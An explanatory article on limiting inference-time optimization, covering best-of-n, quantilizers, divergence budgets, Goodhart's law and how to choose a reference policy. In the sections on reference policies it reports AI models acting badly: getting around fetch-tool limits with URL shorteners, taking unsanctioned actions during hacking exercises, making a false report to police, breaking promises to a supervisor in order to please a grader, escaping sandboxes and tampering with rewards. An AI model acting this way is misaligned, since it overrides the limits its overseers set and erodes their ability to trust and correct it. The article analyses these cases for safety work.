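# Limiting Optimization at Inference Time with Sample Counts and Divergence Budgets

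## What the two settings are and why anyone would limit them

A language model writes by random sampling, so sending the same prompt ten times usually produces ten different answers, some better than others. In inference-time optimization, software collects several answers, scores each one, and returns one that scores well. This happens at inference time, when people use the finished model, so the model itself doesn't change. Two settings control how strongly the process favors high scores: how many answers it samples, and how far the answers it returns, taken as a whole, may differ from what the model would write without this selection. Operators limit both because the scores are imperfect. Favoring high scores more strongly improves the answers up to a point, after which the answers can get worse even as their scores rise.

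The method needs only samples from the model, so it works even on a commercial model whose interface hides the weights and probabilities. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a car manufacturer that wants to adapt a third-party in-car assistant to its own users' feedback. The manufacturer cannot retrain the assistant, but it can ask for several replies and keep the best.

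### The parts, in order

The process starts from a reference policy, written π_ref, which is the model together with its prompt and sampling settings. Its outputs before any selection serve as the baseline. "Policy" is a reinforcement learning term for any rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. Changing the prompt or settings creates a new reference policy, even if the model stays the same.

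The reference policy generates candidates, which can be chat replies, pieces of code, plans, or whole episodes (complete runs of an agent on a task). The sample count, n, is the number of candidates drawn for one decision.

A scorer then ranks them. It may be a reward model (a network trained to predict which of two outputs people will prefer), a suite of software tests, or a second language model acting as judge. The number it gives, the proxy score, stands in for true quality, which is what the operator wants. The two never match exactly. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) attribute the mismatch to scarce human labels and the difficulty of turning an aim like helpfulness or safety into a number.

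The simplest selection rule is best-of-n, which draws n candidates and returns the one with the highest proxy score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) classes this as reranking because the reward model sorts finished answers and is not used for training. When n = 1, the output is an ordinary draw from the reference policy.

### Four plans and the winner's curse

Suppose the checkout page of a web shop is slow and the operator asks a model for a plan to fix it. The model returns four candidate plans, and a judge model scores each out of 100. The true-quality column below shows how the operator would rate each plan after using it for a month, which nobody knows when the plan is chosen.

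| Plan | True quality | Proxy score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: compress the images | 44 | 40 | −4 |
| B: add a database index | 60 | 54 | −6 |
| C: rewrite the query that totals the basket | 84 | 66 | −18 |
| D: store finished checkout pages and reuse them | 52 | 80 | +28 |

Plan D is very fast, but customers sometimes see an out-of-date price. The judge's score accounts for the speed but not the out-of-date prices. Best-of-4 therefore returns plan D, which scores 80 but is actually worth 52, and plan C, the best of the four, comes second.

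The judge in this example has no overall bias. Its errors sum to zero and both columns average 60, so a plan picked at random would on average be worth its score. The plan with the top score tends to disappoint because plans reach the top partly by being good and partly by being overrated. Khalaf and colleagues call this the winner's curse, a term from auction theory, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the same thing happens to any decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value, even when every estimate is unbiased.

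The more options there are, the more the highest estimate tends to overstate the value of its option. If three options are all worth zero, and each is estimated with an error whose standard deviation is one, the highest estimate averages about 0.85, all of it error. With 30 options, the average is around 2, according to the textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explainer.

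### What happens as n rises

Now suppose the reference policy produces only those four plans for this prompt, each with probability 1/4, and the operator varies n. The draws are independent, so the same plan can turn up twice.

| n | Chance of returning plan D | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 44% | 68 | 63 |
| 3 | 58% | 72 | 62 |
| 4 | 68% | 75 | 61 |
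| 8 | 90% | 79 | 55 |

In the table, the proxy score keeps rising as n increases. True quality rises a little, peaks at n = 2, and by n = 8 is lower than a single unscored draw would give. Optimization pressure is how strongly selection favours high proxy scores over what the reference policy would ordinarily produce, and here it grows with every extra candidate. Overoptimization is the range of settings where more selection raises the proxy score but lowers true quality, which in this example starts at n = 3.

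An operator watching only the third column would see no reason to stop. Schweisthal and colleagues found the same split on school mathematics problems, where the score kept rising after accuracy had peaked. The split isn't guaranteed. Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for a class of methods that includes best-of-n, true quality has at most one turning point as the setting increases. Quality could therefore keep rising if the scorer is good enough, or fall from the first extra candidate if the scorer is bad enough. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prove that under minimal conditions on the model and the scorer, best-of-n is optimal when judged by win-rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons that the selected output wins. Their result is for "properly tuned" best-of-n, so the operator still has to choose the number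 of candidates.

The second column of the table illustrates the other setting, the divergence budget. At n = 1 the four plans appear equally often, but at n = 8 nearly all the selected outputs are plan D and plan A almost never appears. Divergence from the reference policy measures how far the mix of outputs has shifted, and a divergence budget is an upper limit on that shift. One kind of budget, the ratio cap, limits how many times likelier any output can become than it was under the reference policy. The most common measure of divergence in research is KL divergence, which is the average, over selected outputs, of the log of how many times likelier selection made them, measured in nats.

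It's easy to see why raising n moves both quantities. The best of eight scores is on average higher than the best of two, and the average can only go up because probability has moved from low-scoring outputs to high-scoring ones. That movement is the divergence. The sample count also puts a ceiling on it. Best-of-n can return an output only if that output is among the n draws, and n draws are at most n times as likely to contain it as one draw is. So best-of-8 can make no output more than eight times likelier. (Plan D, at 90 percent against 25, is 3.6 times likelier.)

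The sample count still limits only the search, while the divergence budget limits how far the resulting distribution of outputs can move from the reference policy. If a scorer gives every candidate the same score and the software breaks ties at random, drawing a thousand candidates produces no divergence. Different methods can also reach the same proxy score at different distances from the reference policy. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which retrains the model to score well. At equal average scores, human labelers rated the two about equally good, but the retrained model was farther from the starting model in KL divergence.

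Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, saw the same thing and concluded against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods. Some changes to a model increase divergence without affecting the score, and a well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal within a small budget. They found that KL divergence did track the results cleanly for a fixed method.

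### Two ways a proxy fails under pressure

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) splits it into four mechanisms, two of which matter most here.

Regressional Goodhart is the winner's curse under another name. The proxy equals true quality plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy selects for both. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare it to drafting a basketball team on height alone: height does go with ability, but the tall team will be less good than its height suggests. Gao and colleagues give the arithmetic for the simplest case, where quality and noise are independent and both follow a bell curve. If the noise averages zero, an output that scores s points above average is better than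 average by an expected

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, half of every point is real. A plan that scores 20 points above average is, on expectation, 10 points better.

In this simple case true quality rises with the score, only more slowly. Regressional Goodhart alone is therefore a reason to distrust the winning score and to be sparing with the number of candidates. If scores follow a bell curve, going from 3 candidates to 30 raises the top score by only a little over one standard deviation, and part of that gain is noise. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior expectation before choosing. If all the estimates are equally noisy and share one prior, shrinking corrects the forecast without changing the winner, but if the noise is uneven, it can also change the winner. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat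 It* imagines ten boxes of coins. One holds 50 coins and is labelled exactly. The other nine hold 45 each but have very noisy labels, one of which happens to read 60. Choosing the box with the highest label therefore yields 45 coins instead of 50.

The case for a limit is stronger if large errors are less rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where over-optimizing is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that the form depends on the tail of the error distribution, and that harm is more likely when the tail is long. An operator will seldom know the tail's shape, because the errors in it are rare and a validation set of ordinary size may contain none.

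Extremal Goodhart is a different failure, in which the proxy tracks quality well among ordinary outputs but not among unusual ones. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind passes the speed it was built for, so its readings predict damage well only up to that speed. For language models, Gao and colleagues suggest the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Plan D also fits this pattern. A faster checkout is better among ordinary plans, but not when a plan gets its speed by skipping work the shop needs.

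This is the failure that can make true quality fall, and Gao and colleagues thought it was mainly responsible for the falls they measured, since simple noise could not have produced them. Demski and Garrabrant point out that weak optimization may never reach the region where the proxy fails, so tests at that level look fine and give little warning. Staying among typical outputs protects against this failure, and a divergence budget is a direct attempt to do that. Stiennon and colleagues penalized their retrained model for KL divergence partly to keep its summaries close to the kind the reward model had seen in training.

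Manheim and Garrabrant's other two mechanisms are causal and adversarial Goodhart. Causal Goodhart arises when acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal, as when a teacher raises grades by editing them. Adversarial Goodhart arises when another agent games the proxy. Gao and colleagues left the adversarial kind out of their analysis because their GPT-3-era models were too weak for it. They warned that their curves might break down for stronger models, so their numbers may not apply to current ones.

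### Where the two ideas came from

The proposal to limit selection is older than the use of best-of-n on large language models and came from a different field. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), writing about idealized agents, proposed the quantilizer, a rule that returns a random draw from the top fraction q of the reference policy's outputs, ranked by proxy score. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, motivates the rule with the example of a machine whose goal is to win money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. Best-of-n entered language-model work five years later as a measuring tool, when Stiennon and colleagues drew up to 2,048 summaries of a Reddit post to test how well different scorers held up under optimization. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) then used it to get better answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word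 Problems*, they sampled 100 solutions to each problem and returned the one that a trained verifier ranked highest. They also found that accuracy fell beyond 400 candidates, and suspected that the search had begun to turn up wrong solutions that fooled the verifier.

### What a limit leaves as it was

Limiting selection does not repair the scorer. In the checkout example, the average true quality with the faulty judge is at most 63 for any n. If the judge is corrected to give plan D the correct score of 52, best-of-8 reaches about 82. A low n kept the damage small, but most of the available gain came from fixing that one score, which no setting of n or the budget could have achieved.

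A limit also does not make the reference policy safe. Selection can only return what the reference policy produces, and a tighter limit makes the results more like its ordinary output, including its faults. If all four plans had written customers' card numbers to a log file, the selected plan would have done so at every value of n. A limit does not fix poor coverage either. Coverage is how much probability the reference policy gives to good outputs, and when it is poor, a small sample will mostly contain poor candidates. MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that quantilizers depend strongly on the distribution they draw from. Demski and Garrabrant compare quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely safe, but they count finding a trusted distribution among the method's unsolved problems.

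## Choosing the reference policy

How much a divergence budget protects depends on how the reference policy behaves. Suppose the web shop's model writes customers' card numbers to a log file in one plan in 1,000. Under a ratio cap of 8, selection can raise that to at most 8 in 1,000. If the model does it in one plan in five, the same cap allows it every time, because eight times 20 percent is more than 100 percent. A behaviour that the reference never shows stays at zero under any cap.

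The reference policy also determines how large a divergence budget and sample count a useful result requires. If 30 percent of the reference's outputs are good, a rule that returns only good ones has to make them 3.3 times likelier, which is a KL divergence of 1.2 nats. If only 1 percent are good, the factor is 100 and the divergence is 4.6 nats. Four draws include at least one good output 76 percent of the time in the first case, while even a hundred draws do so only 63 percent of the time in the second. An operator who picks a very cautious reference that rarely produces good outputs will be tempted to raise the sample count or the divergence budget, and the scorer's errors do the most damage when those limits are loose.

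### Settings that belong to the reference

Temperature is the reference policy setting whose effect is easiest to work out. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A temperature of T raises each possible token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Temperatures below 1 shift probability toward the likely tokens, and temperatures above 1 shift it toward the unlikely ones. Truncation drops the least likely tokens. Top-p sampling, a common form of truncation, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

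Suppose an agent on the shop's server chooses its next action with a single token. It can add an index (the ordinary choice), rewrite the query (less common but better), or delete old orders (harmful).

| Sampling settings | Add index | Rewrite query | Delete orders | Most deletion that a ratio cap of 8 permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 8% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
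| Temperature 1.5 | 79% | 17% | 3.9% | 31% |
| Temperature 1, top-p 0.95 | 91% | 9% | 0% | 0% |

The model and the cap are the same in every row, yet the permitted rate of deletion ranges from zero to 31 percent. Lowering the temperature makes the agent safer here, but it also makes the best action nine times rarer. Truncation looks ideal here only because the harmful action happened to be the rarest. If the probabilities of the rewrite and the deletion at temperature 1 had been swapped, top-p would have removed the rewrite and kept the deletion. Truncation also works token by token, so a harmful plan made entirely of fairly likely tokens gets through. If an operator audits the model with truncation on and then samples with it off, the sampling policy exceeds every finite KL budget before any selection, because it can produce outputs that had zero probability under the audited reference.

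The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, affects the model's behavior in ways that no formula predicts. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, learned this in summer 2026, when Claude gained access to real computer systems during several hacking exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests that the false statement may have led Claude to question whether the systems were real. Anthropic now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access," and to confirm that every task is solvable, because agents facing an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. The mix of tasks therefore also affects the baseline.

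The tools available to a model determine which actions it can take. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web fetch tool* describes how an operator can restrict Claude to listed domains, limit the number of requests or switch the tool off. Removing a tool sets the probability of any action that requires it to zero, and no amount of selection can raise that probability. Partial restrictions are less dependable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. Safety filters that block some inputs and outputs are also part of the reference policy, so a model tested with filters and then run without them is a new reference.

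### Four candidates for the role

In theory, the most trustworthy reference policy is the behavior of careful people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) point out in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that the operator only needs to trust these people to avoid the particular outcomes at issue. If no demonstrator would ever delete customer records, any finite KL budget measured from the demonstrators rules it out. In practice, however, nobody can sample from a file of human demonstrations when a new prompt arrives, or calculate how likely a person was to write a given text. The demonstrations also cover only what the demonstrators can do.

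A model trained to imitate people solves the practical problem, since the operator can draw as many samples as they want and, if the weights are available, compute exact probabilities. A base model, trained only to predict a very large body of text, imitates everyone who wrote that text. Fine-tuning it on chosen demonstrations narrows this to people the operator trusts. Because an imitator wasn't trained to score well, its mistakes are less likely to be ones that a scorer happens to reward. However, it spreads its probability thinly over many kinds of output, so a base model can produce an excellent answer but may also continue a question with more questions. An imitator's safety depends on how closely it matches what the demonstrators would have done in situations they never faced.

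An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on examples of following instructions, and usually on human preferences. A much larger share of its answers are usable and it declines many harmful requests, so a small n is often enough. But preference training has already moved it toward outputs that a reward model rates highly. If that reward model overrated long answers and the operator's scorer does too, the reference is already partly overoptimized, and the budget covers only the divergence that selection adds.

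Models trained heavily by reinforcement learning have the best coverage on work that software can check, such as code and mathematics. On hard tasks they may be the only candidates that succeed often enough for a small sample count to work. Their safety case is the weakest of the four, because training rewards whatever the automatic graders accept, including cheating that the graders miss. In 2026 the strongest commercial models have had a lot of this training, so an operator who wants a reference with less of it may have to use an older or smaller model. That seems worth doing wherever the older or smaller model already succeeds in, say, one attempt out of three.

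### Why an imitator is not as safe as the people it imitates

Cohen and colleagues show that selected outputs can be close to an imitator in KL divergence, and the imitator close to the people it learned from, without the outputs being close to those people. Suppose the people never delete orders and the imitator does so once in 100 decisions. The divergence of the people from the imitator is then only 0.01 nats. If an operator returns the imitator's outputs without any selection, their divergence from the imitator is zero, but their divergence from the people is infinite because they include something the people never do.

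The difference comes from the direction in which divergence is measured. Training on demonstrations penalizes an imitator heavily for ruling out something people do and very little for leaving some probability on things they don't do, while safety requires a heavy penalty for the second and little for the first. Caps on probability ratios multiply (a cap of 8 on top of a cap of 3 gives a cap of 24), but ordinary imitation training doesn't cap how much more likely an action is under the imitator than under the people it imitates.

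Cohen and colleagues then ask how much room this leaves for an optimizer. Their theorem concerns an idealized imitator that weighs every computable explanation of the demonstrators' behaviour. It gives an explanation a starting weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, so that simpler explanations count for more, and updates the weights as it sees more behaviour. Take any event E that has never happened before, any scoring rule U, and any score v below the best achievable one. Once E occurs, there is a policy π that expects to score more than v and satisfies

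KL(π ‖ imitator) < [d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)] / log 2.

Here K of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it, ξ is the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant. The bound is small if the scoring rule and the event are simple and the product vξ is easy to compute.

The proof takes any program that explains the demonstrators' behavior and constructs a second one that behaves identically until E happens, then pursues a near-maximal score. Suppose the second program is 20 bits longer, which is unrealistically short but keeps the arithmetic easy. Its starting weight is then about a millionth of the original's. Since E has never happened, both programs have predicted every past action equally well, so the data cannot change their relative weights. The imitator must therefore still assign a probability of about one in a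 million to people pursuing the score as soon as E happens. A policy that does this uses about 14 nats of the divergence budget in total, however long it continues.

In a new situation, a careful imitator is uncertain what its demonstrators would do, so it cannot rule out many things they would avoid, and an optimizer can find those things. More training data helps very little. The amount of data does not appear in the bound, and matters only because the simplest event that has not yet happened gets more complex over time. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

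The theorem proves that such policies exist, but a given search may not find them, and the theorem's imitator is impossible to build exactly. So the paper includes an experiment with a real model, the base version of Mixtral-8x7B. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation, and an agent built on the same model learned to play the teacher. After each student reply, a small classifier scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens, over which the agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats, measured from the base model. With the usual per-token penalty, the agent had either ignored the penalty once it found a rewarding strategy or never learned anything, so Cohen and colleagues built the limit into the agent instead.

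With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a reward of 0.5 because an empty reply counts as neutral. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the conversation was silent, the base model predicted more silence, so continuing added almost no divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the episode. With 10 nats, it moved toward the same behaviour with moderate success. GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, rated the base model's teaching better in 85 percent of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89 percent with the 20-nat agents.

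A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the base model but more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the model had learned. The experiment showed that an agent can adopt a simple, unhumanlike habit with little divergence from an imitator, though the harm here was only rudeness. It did not confirm the theorem's claim that high-scoring policies are simple because they score highly.

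Best-of-n is a much weaker optimizer than this agent. It can multiply an output's probability by at most n, so its KL divergence is at most the natural log of n, or 2.1 nats for one best-of-8 decision. Reaching 10 nats in a single decision would take at least 22,000 candidates. However, ten best-of-8 decisions in one episode can add up to as much as 21 nats. In the experiment, longer conversations had at least as large a share of empty replies as shorter ones with the same total budget, so a low average KL divergence per token did not prevent them. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to track the total KL divergence.

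### An imitator that asks for help

The paper proposes a more pessimistic imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of the most plausible explanations of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any explanation in the set assigns it. Suppose one explanation gives the index 70 percent and the rewrite 30 percent, and another gives them 90 and 10 percent. The pessimistic imitator gives the index 70 percent and the rewrite 10 percent, and it stops and asks a person the remaining 20 percent of the time.

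If the true explanation is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrators, a guarantee that an ordinary imitator lacks. Designers can make the set wide enough to contain the true explanation with any probability below 1. A wider set makes the imitator ask for help more often, although Cohen and colleagues proved in earlier work that the chance of asking shrinks toward zero over time.

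Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator with a practical amount of computation. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set of explanations, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this approach where a catastrophe is possible, since all of the models might miss the same thing. They also accept that staying near human behaviour may limit a system that could outperform people.

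### Can a deployed model be the baseline?

Most operators will use a commercial model, so they need to know what it does before any selection. Besides the URL shorteners, Anthropic's October 2026 report covers cases where Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around a token or fee that guarded some data, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 falsely told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

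Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the incidents minimal. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, notes that Anthropic's report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs in which they occurred. This makes it hard to set a budget from the report, because a ratio cap is only useful when there is a rate to multiply. Anthropic responded by changing the reference, switching off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that new monitoring works reliably.

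One rate is available, but it comes from a much riskier setting. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs, or 21 percent. If a reference policy took such actions at that rate, a ratio cap of 5 would permit them in every run. Best-of-4 would return a run with such actions 61 percent of the time if the scorer ranked those runs highest.

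Selecting among whole episodes has a further problem, because discarding a run does not undo what the agent did in it. The chance that at least one of four runs includes an unsanctioned action is also 61 percent, whichever run the scorer returns. The operator should therefore either run the episodes in a sandbox, an isolated environment where actions have no outside effect, or select among plans before the agent carries any of them out.

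The AISI figure does not indicate how Claude behaves in general. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from training, testing and other sources. It found four cases of unauthorized access to real systems, all from exercises that one outside partner had built, and no others as severe. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking for a cyberattack. The two figures come from different references, and an average over a broad mix of tasks can hide a high rate on one kind of task. Better wording may not lower that rate. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of harm but still took offensive actions.

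Reinforcement learning may be part of the cause. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described an automatic grader that rewarded a certain coding style and users who preferred the opposite style. For another copy, they swapped the preferences. They then compared the code the two copies wrote to see whether the grader or the users had more influence. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew as training went on, though the growth was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The results changed much less when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader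 involved.

Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87 percent of the time when the documents had said that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9 percent when they had said that it rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40 and 24 percent. Neither checkpoint is the o3 that OpenAI released, so these rates do not describe a deployed product.

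Evidence from Anthropic's own training supports the same conclusion. In spring 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10 percent of its reinforcement learning environments for defects, including tasks on which a model could cheat. It then deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's released models did not misbehave to that degree in the same simulations.

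Because the scorer is also a grader, a reward-seeking reference may write candidates to please it, and their errors would then not be accidental. This is adversarial Goodhart, and it is present even at n = 1. A divergence budget cannot remove it, because the budget keeps outputs close to the policy that is gaming the scorer. A deployed model can still be a reasonable baseline for a task where the operator has measured its behaviour and its tools can do little damage. But Cohen and colleagues' argument relies on the operator being able to trust the human demonstrators never to do the thing in question, and a deployed model has not earned that trust.

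### Questions to answer before adopting a reference

- What exactly is the reference? The record should include the model version, system prompt, temperature, truncation, tools and safety filters. A change to any of them calls for new measurements.
- Which outcomes must never happen, and how often do they happen in unselected runs on this task, with these tools? Multiplying that rate by the planned ratio cap shows whether the cap offers any protection. (Estimating very low rates takes an audit of its own.)
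- Could removing a tool or a permission make the outcome impossible? That is usually more dependable than a tighter budget.
- How often is an unselected output good? If the answer is one in a hundred, a better prompt or a more capable reference will probably help more than a larger n.
- Has the model had training against a grader that resembles the scorer? One cheap check is to compare its outputs when the prompt mentions scoring and when it doesn't. A difference is a warning. The absence of one proves little, since a capable model may recognize the test.
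- Do candidates take effect before selection? If they do, every draw carries the full risk of a run.
- What does the model do in a situation that the audit did not cover, and is there a person it can ask?

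## Choosing what the divergence budget measures

After choosing a reference policy, an operator must choose how to measure divergence from it. The usual choices are a ratio cap, chi-squared divergence and KL divergence. All three are based on the ratio of an output's probability under the selection rule to its probability under the reference policy, but they can rank two selection rules differently, and they differ greatly in how well they protect against rare outputs.

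### One ratio, summarized three ways

Let π be the distribution of outputs after selection. The likelihood ratio of an output y is

L(y) = π(y) / π_ref(y),

which is how many times likelier selection has made it. Each budget limits a different summary of L:

- A ratio cap of c requires L(y) ≤ c for every output.
- Chi-squared divergence is the average of L over selected outputs, minus one: χ² = Σ π(y) L(y) − 1. It also equals the average of (L − 1)² over reference outputs.
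- KL divergence is the average of log L over selected outputs: KL = Σ π(y) log L(y).

In the checkout example, each of the four plans has a reference probability of 1/4. Best-of-2 returns plans D, C, B and A with probabilities 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, so their ratios to the reference probability are 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and 0.25. The largest ratio is 1.75, chi-squared is 0.31 and KL is 0.17 nats.

The measures differ most in how they treat a very large ratio. If selection makes an output 1,000 times more likely, that output counts as 1,000 in the chi-squared average but only 6.9 in the KL average. The ratio cap takes no average, so a single such output violates any cap below 1,000.

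*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) places all three in one family, the Rényi divergences. Each has an order, and higher orders give more weight to large ratios. Order 1 is KL, order 2 is log(1 + χ²), and infinite order is the log of the largest ratio. The divergence never falls as the order rises, so a ratio cap of c also limits chi-squared to c − 1 and KL to log c. The reverse doesn't hold, since a small KL divergence puts no limit on the other two.

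### The formulas for best-of-n and the quantilizer

Suppose the scores are continuous, so no two outputs tie. An output's proxy quantile, u, is the share of reference outputs that score below it. For an ordinary draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 throughout that range.

All n draws fall below u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's density is the derivative, n·u^(n−1). Since the reference density is 1, this is also the likelihood ratio. It rises with u to a maximum of n at u = 1.

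For KL, the log of the ratio is log n + (n − 1) log u. Under the winner's density, log u averages −1/n, which gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

For chi-squared, integrating the squared ratio from 0 to 1 and subtracting one gives

χ² = n²/(2n − 1) − 1 = (n − 1)²/(2n − 1).

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives both formulas and several others. The winner's average quantile is n/(n + 1). This is also its win rate against a fresh reference draw when the scorer is the judge, because each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to score highest and best-of-n chooses from n of them.

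The quantilizer is simpler to analyze because it multiplies the probability of every output in the top fraction q by 1/q and sets all other probabilities to zero. Every selected output has the same ratio, so the divergences can be calculated without averaging. The largest ratio is 1/q, chi-squared is 1/q − 1 and KL is log(1/q). The average quantile is 1 − q/2, the midpoint of the top fraction.

| Rule | Largest ratio | Chi-squared | KL (nats) | Average quantile |
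|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-10 | 10 | 4.26 | 1.40 | 0.909 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 2.30 | 0.950 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.19 | 5.3 | 4.26 | 1.66 | 0.905 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.246 | 4.1 | 3.07 | 1.40 | 0.877 |

Whether the quantilizer or best-of-10 is better depends on which divergence matters to the operator. Under a ratio cap of 10, the quantilizer scores 0.950 and best-of-10 scores 0.909, and no rule can beat the quantilizer (the next section gives the proof). Under a KL budget of 1.40 nats, the quantilizer has to widen its top fraction to 0.246, which lowers its score to 0.877, below best-of-10's 0.909. Under a chi-squared budget of 4.26, the two score almost the same.

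Best-of-10 is also close to optimal under the KL budget. For a given KL budget, weighting each reference output by e^(score/λ) gives the highest average score, where a smaller λ means stronger selection. If the score is the quantile itself, this rule averages 0.9095 at 1.40 nats, compared with 0.9091 for best-of-10. The best rule for a chi-squared budget, which Zhang and colleagues derive as a special case, weights each output by how far its score exceeds a threshold. It averages 0.916 at a chi-squared of 4.26.

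Best-of-n also does well on real models. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) compared its average reward on a safety task and a summarization task with the highest that any method could reach at the same KL divergence. Best-of-n came close to that limit at every n they tried, while PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement learning methods, stayed well below it.

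The operator can estimate the limit using only scored samples from the reference, weighting each sample by e^(score/λ). The weighted average score minus the plain average estimates the gain. The weighted average score divided by λ, minus the log of the average weight, estimates the KL divergence. Repeating this for several values of λ traces the whole curve of gain against KL divergence before any training or selection. At small λ, a few top-scoring samples dominate the estimates, so the operator needs a large batch. The curve shows gains in proxy score, and the gap between those and true gains can widen as λ shrinks.

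The measure of success and the amount of computation can also change the ranking. Sriraman and Block contrast their optimality result for win rate with expected reward, for which best-of-n is statistically suboptimal. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) studies a rule that keeps drawing until a score passes a threshold, which produces the same distribution as a quantilizer. This rule gives a lower win rate than best-of-n at equal KL, but more reward for a given amount of computation. With a threshold that one output in ten passes, it takes ten draws on average and reaches 0.950, while best-of-10 takes ten draws and reaches 0.909.

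### When outputs repeat or tie

Many papers used log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. The true divergence can be lower when a model generates the same output more than once or when different outputs get the same score. Both happen in practice, and a test suite may give hundreds of programs the same score.

An output with reference probability p covers an interval of length p on the quantile scale, and its ratio is the average of n·u^(n−1) over that interval. Plan D covers the top quarter, so its ratio under best-of-2 is 1.75 rather than 2. This averaging lowers all three measures. For best-of-2, the formulas give a chi-squared of 0.33 and a KL of 0.19, while the true values are 0.31 and 0.17.

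The gap can grow without limit. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. However many candidates the software draws, it can at most return the better output every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.40 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

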